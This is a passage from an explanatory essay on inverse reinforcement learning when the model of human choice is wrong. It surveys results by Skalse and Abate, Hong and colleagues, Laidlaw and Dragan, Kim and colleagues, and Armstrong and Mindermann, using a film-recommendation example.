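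Such estimates needn't converge. If an option gives 40 or 60 points at random, its remembered value is always 10 points away from its average of 50, so the errors add up to 10T, which is more than the Boltzmann guarantee allows. When each option always gives the same reward, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, remembering only the latest reward is harmless, but the drift still causes errors. After a long run of 80-point choices, the remembered value of a 30-point option drifts up towards 80, so the person returns to it more often than a Boltzmann learner who knew its value would. A predictor would then underestimate the gap between the two options. This kind of forgetting makes sense if rewards change over time.

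### What survives a wrong model

A predictor with the wrong model can still get some things right, and Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which ones in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a predictor that has unlimited data, assumes Boltzmann choice, and finds a reward function to match the observed behaviour. They then ask what this reward function has in common with the true one.

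The inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward whenever the observed person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often (Theorem 3.1). How her other choices are distributed doesn't matter. But for it to rank *all* policies correctly, she has to be a Boltzmann agent, and the predictor can be wrong only about her β (Theorem 3.2).

Suppose the film viewer watches thrillers 70 percent of the time and each of the other three genres 10 percent of the time, whatever she thinks of them. A Boltzmann predictor correctly infers that thrillers are her favourite, but it also infers that she likes comedies and documentaries equally, although she rates them at 0.7 and 0.1. The habit in the earlier example causes similar errors. A weak habit exaggerates the inferred gap between the options but leaves the favourite correct, while a strong one can make the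 worse option the most frequent choice, so that the predictor infers the wrong favourite.

A person who is still learning may not meet the condition of Theorem 3.1 either. After her twelve evenings of sampling, the viewer had watched every genre equally often.

According to Skalse and Abate, the optimality model, which assumes perfect choice, is not robust to any misspecification. This is one reason to prefer the Boltzmann model, even for someone who doesn't fit it.

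When choices have consequences, a predictor also needs the discount factor and the transition rule to infer the reward itself. Skalse and Abate show that if either is wrong, the inferred reward may not have the right optimal policies. Two years later, their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proved that even a nearly correct value does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, contrary to what they had expected. However small the error in the discount factor, some reward functions lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5, the level at which two rankings of policies are roughly unrelated.

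A small error in the assumed discount factor can distort the inferred preferences when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 99 today and 100 tomorrow. An observer who knows the value of today's reward but assumes a factor of 0.98 would infer that tomorrow's is worth 99/0.98, or about 101. That error of 1 hardly matters if her other rewards differ by tens, but it can reverse the preferences the observer infers if they differ by tenths. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 in the discount factor are likely.

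Proposition 6 avoids this problem because it concerns only action-values. The discount factor and transition rule matter once someone converts those values into rewards for use in another environment.

### Small errors in the model

The 2024 paper shows that a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their reward functions are almost as far apart as the STARC scale allows (Theorem 3).

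For example, in a bandit with β = 1, someone who prefers thrillers to comedies by 0.01 picks thrillers 50.25 percent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks them 49.75 percent of the time. A bias of half a percentage point would make the first person look like the second. STARC ignores how strong preferences are, and the two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. But a service that confused the two people would lose only 0.01 in reward per film.

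*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the ordinary squared distance between reward parameters, which is only 0.0004 for the two viewers above, whose gaps are 0.01 and −0.01. The paper reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it begins with a negative result. When actions are continuous, a person can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the observer to an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance (Theorem 2).

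To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person to fit the observed data. Suppose the observer sees one action. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that if her reward has one particular form, she is vastly more likely to act within a tiny window around that action. If the window is narrow enough, her behaviour barely differs from the model overall, but the observed action is strong evidence for that form of reward. An observer using the plain Boltzmann model misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right, since her bias has to be exactly around the action the observer happened to see.

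Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where KL is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's in the states she visits (Theorem 3). A better model of people therefore guarantees a better bound on the reward. The theorem also assumes that the data would identify the reward uniquely if the model were right.

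The strength of the bound depends on c. For two actions and an unknown gap, the Boltzmann model's c is the smallest value of β²p(1 − p) over the gaps the observer considers possible, where p is the probability of choosing the better action. If the gap can be as large as 1, the factor 2/c is about 5 at β = 2 and about 93 at β = 8. The bound is therefore weaker for people who rarely make mistakes, just as Proposition 5 is weaker when the smallest choice probability κ is tiny.

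An error can matter even when the divergence is small. In the habit example with h = 1, the person takes the better option 84 percent of the time, while the model predicts 73 percent, a divergence of 0.036. The bound allows an error of up to 0.42 in the gap. The actual error is 0.34, about two thirds of the gap.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. With *k* actions and rewards of at most R in size, it is at most

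2kR × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)),

where γ and γ′ are the true and assumed factors. For four actions, R = 1 and factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this gives 7.3. The divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that expects her to choose at random is only 1.4, so the bound guarantees very little here.

In their simulations, the reward error rose smoothly with the divergence, whether the person underestimated chance, overvalued the near future, or was still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The researchers simulated the learner by stopping an algorithm's training early, so the observer watched one fixed policy from partway through learning, not a series of improving policies.

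They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten and used it as the true human. They then started with a model of near-optimal play and mixed in more and more of the human policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. It is encouraging that no sudden large error appeared along the way, but the model was bound to become accurate once it consisted entirely of the policy it was meant to predict, and the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad.

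The 2024 paper criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, for using a distance that doesn't track how reward functions rank policies, and for leaving it unclear when strong log-concavity holds. These objections are sound, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. But the pessimistic theorems are also limited, because they cover every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that nearly cancel and those with hardly any preferences. A designer who can rule out such functions may get much better guarantees, as the 2024 paper accepts, provided the true reward isn't one of them.

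### The same mistake every day

A Boltzmann agent makes a new random choice each time, but people repeat their choices. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If we know that she only wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats her earlier choices as independent mistakes.

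Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that she picks a whole policy at random and then sticks to it. The probability of each policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward). After a few walks, an observer can work out which policy she probably has. They tested their model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted people's actions far better than the usual Boltzmann model, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. In some environments, the usual model was no better than a random baseline.

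These tests concern prediction when the players' goal is already known. Laidlaw and Dragan hope the model will also help infer unknown rewards, but repeated choices by the same person make that harder. Suppose each commuter chooses once between two routes and never changes, route B is better by 0.5, and β = 2. Then 27 percent take the worse route forever. An observer who counts a hundred walks by one of them as a hundred separate choices will be almost certain that she prefers the worse route. Watching more of her walks doesn't help, because her policy never converges to the Boltzmann policy for her reward, as the observer assumes it does. Observing more commuters would help if they all wanted the same thing, because the shares of 73 and 27 percent give the correct gap between the routes.

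### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

An observer can also avoid assuming any pattern in people's mistakes and assume only a limit on how much the mistakes cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people who share a reward function but are imperfect in different ways. Each demonstrator k comes with a number εₖ, the most by which her behaviour falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps every reward function r for which

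best achievable reward under r − demonstrator k's reward under r ≤ εₖ

holds for all the demonstrators. Each additional demonstrator can only shrink this set.

In a bandit, this gives the inequality gap(a) ≤ f(T)/N(a) again. If someone loses at most 0.2 per round on average and takes an option half the time, that option's gap is at most 0.4. The bound applies to the people in the 90-choice experiment whose regret grew linearly, because it requires only that their average loss be limited, not that it go to zero.

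Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the set becomes informative. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions in nearly the same proportions as an optimal agent, and the mixture's average ε is small (Theorem 3.6). The second is that for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out (Theorem 3.7). This second condition doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. But for the final error to be at most δ, the limits that rule out the wrong reward functions have to be within δ of the demonstrators' actual shortfalls under suitable reference rewards.

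They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each knew only one portal. They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes noisily optimal behaviour much as the Boltzmann model does. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

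| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Limits on mistakes | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Limits on mistakes | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method barely improved in the second test because almost every demonstrator walked past almost every portal, and the method treated this shared mistake as a preference. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The scores learned with their method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for maximum entropy and 50 percent for a constant score.

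The method's weak point is the limits it places on loss. If an observer assumes that someone loses at most 0.05 when she loses 0.1, the set can exclude the true reward function. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while checking the results. That works when there is an independent measure of success, which an observer of someone's private tastes usually lacks. The demonstrators also have to want the same thing, so the method suits workers with a common task better than film viewers.

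### Could she be pursuing what she hates?

We have to know something about what a person wants before we can know how much she loses by her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general objection. They use *planner* to mean whatever connects a person's reward to her behaviour, including all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

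For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function (Theorem 1). The one-line proof chooses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. A viewer who watches a thriller every night may love thrillers and choose well, hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or have no preferences and watch them by reflex. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover them.

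A wrong model can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. If one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which, the most it can lose is 2. Its safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses 1 on average.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't remove this excess freedom by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner together. The explanation with no preferences is about as short as possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human biases would be longer. We can also turn any account into its opposite, with almost no change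 in length, by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. The argument isn't a complete proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the sensible answer. But choosing that language would itself assume something about what people want.

The objection still applies when we watch someone learn. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can include the whole history, so their setting covers behaviour that changes with experience. The viewer who samples four genres and settles on thrillers could be discovering what she likes, or discovering what she dislikes most and pursuing it. Her choices would be the same in both cases. The no-regret assumption excludes the second case only by definition, since she would then be losing as much as possible every evening.

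The two stories call for opposite recommendations, so the difference between them matters for a service meant to help her. A service that only forecasts her choices needn't decide between them, because both imply that she will watch a thriller tomorrow.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a better reply themselves. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A designer could build some of these assumptions into a machine. They are why nobody seriously believes that the viewer pursues what she hates, even though her viewing record doesn't rule it out.

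Others have tried to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar attempt that either starts by assuming people are close to noisily rational or trains on cases where the reward is known.

Training on known rewards is roughly what laboratory experiments do. The experimenter sets the points, watches how people choose, and fits a model of how they learn. A predictor could then use that model where the rewards are unknown. This approach assumes that participants want the points. A bored participant who pressed keys at random to finish sooner would seem to have high regret, though she may have been doing exactly what she wanted. The approach also assumes that people learn the same way elsewhere,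 which is doubtful if their randomness changes with something as simple as the length of the task.

A model of learning makes some mistakes less likely, such as counting three sampled comedies as three pieces of evidence that a viewer prefers comedy. But it can also lead the service to dismiss choices that reflected real preferences. Suppose a viewer watches documentaries for a month and then switches to thrillers. She may have learned that she prefers thrillers, her taste may have changed, or she may like both and have had enough of documentaries. Under a learning model with a fixed reward, the service has to treat the documentaries as mistakes or experiments.

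The Boltzmann model leaves the same kind of choice open even after learning has ended. If the viewer watches a documentary one evening in ten, the formula fits equally well whether those evenings are slips or, as Rawat and Rust would argue, sensible responses to something the observer can't see, such as her mood. Hiding the documentaries would help her if she chose them by mistake, but otherwise it would take away films she wanted on those evenings.
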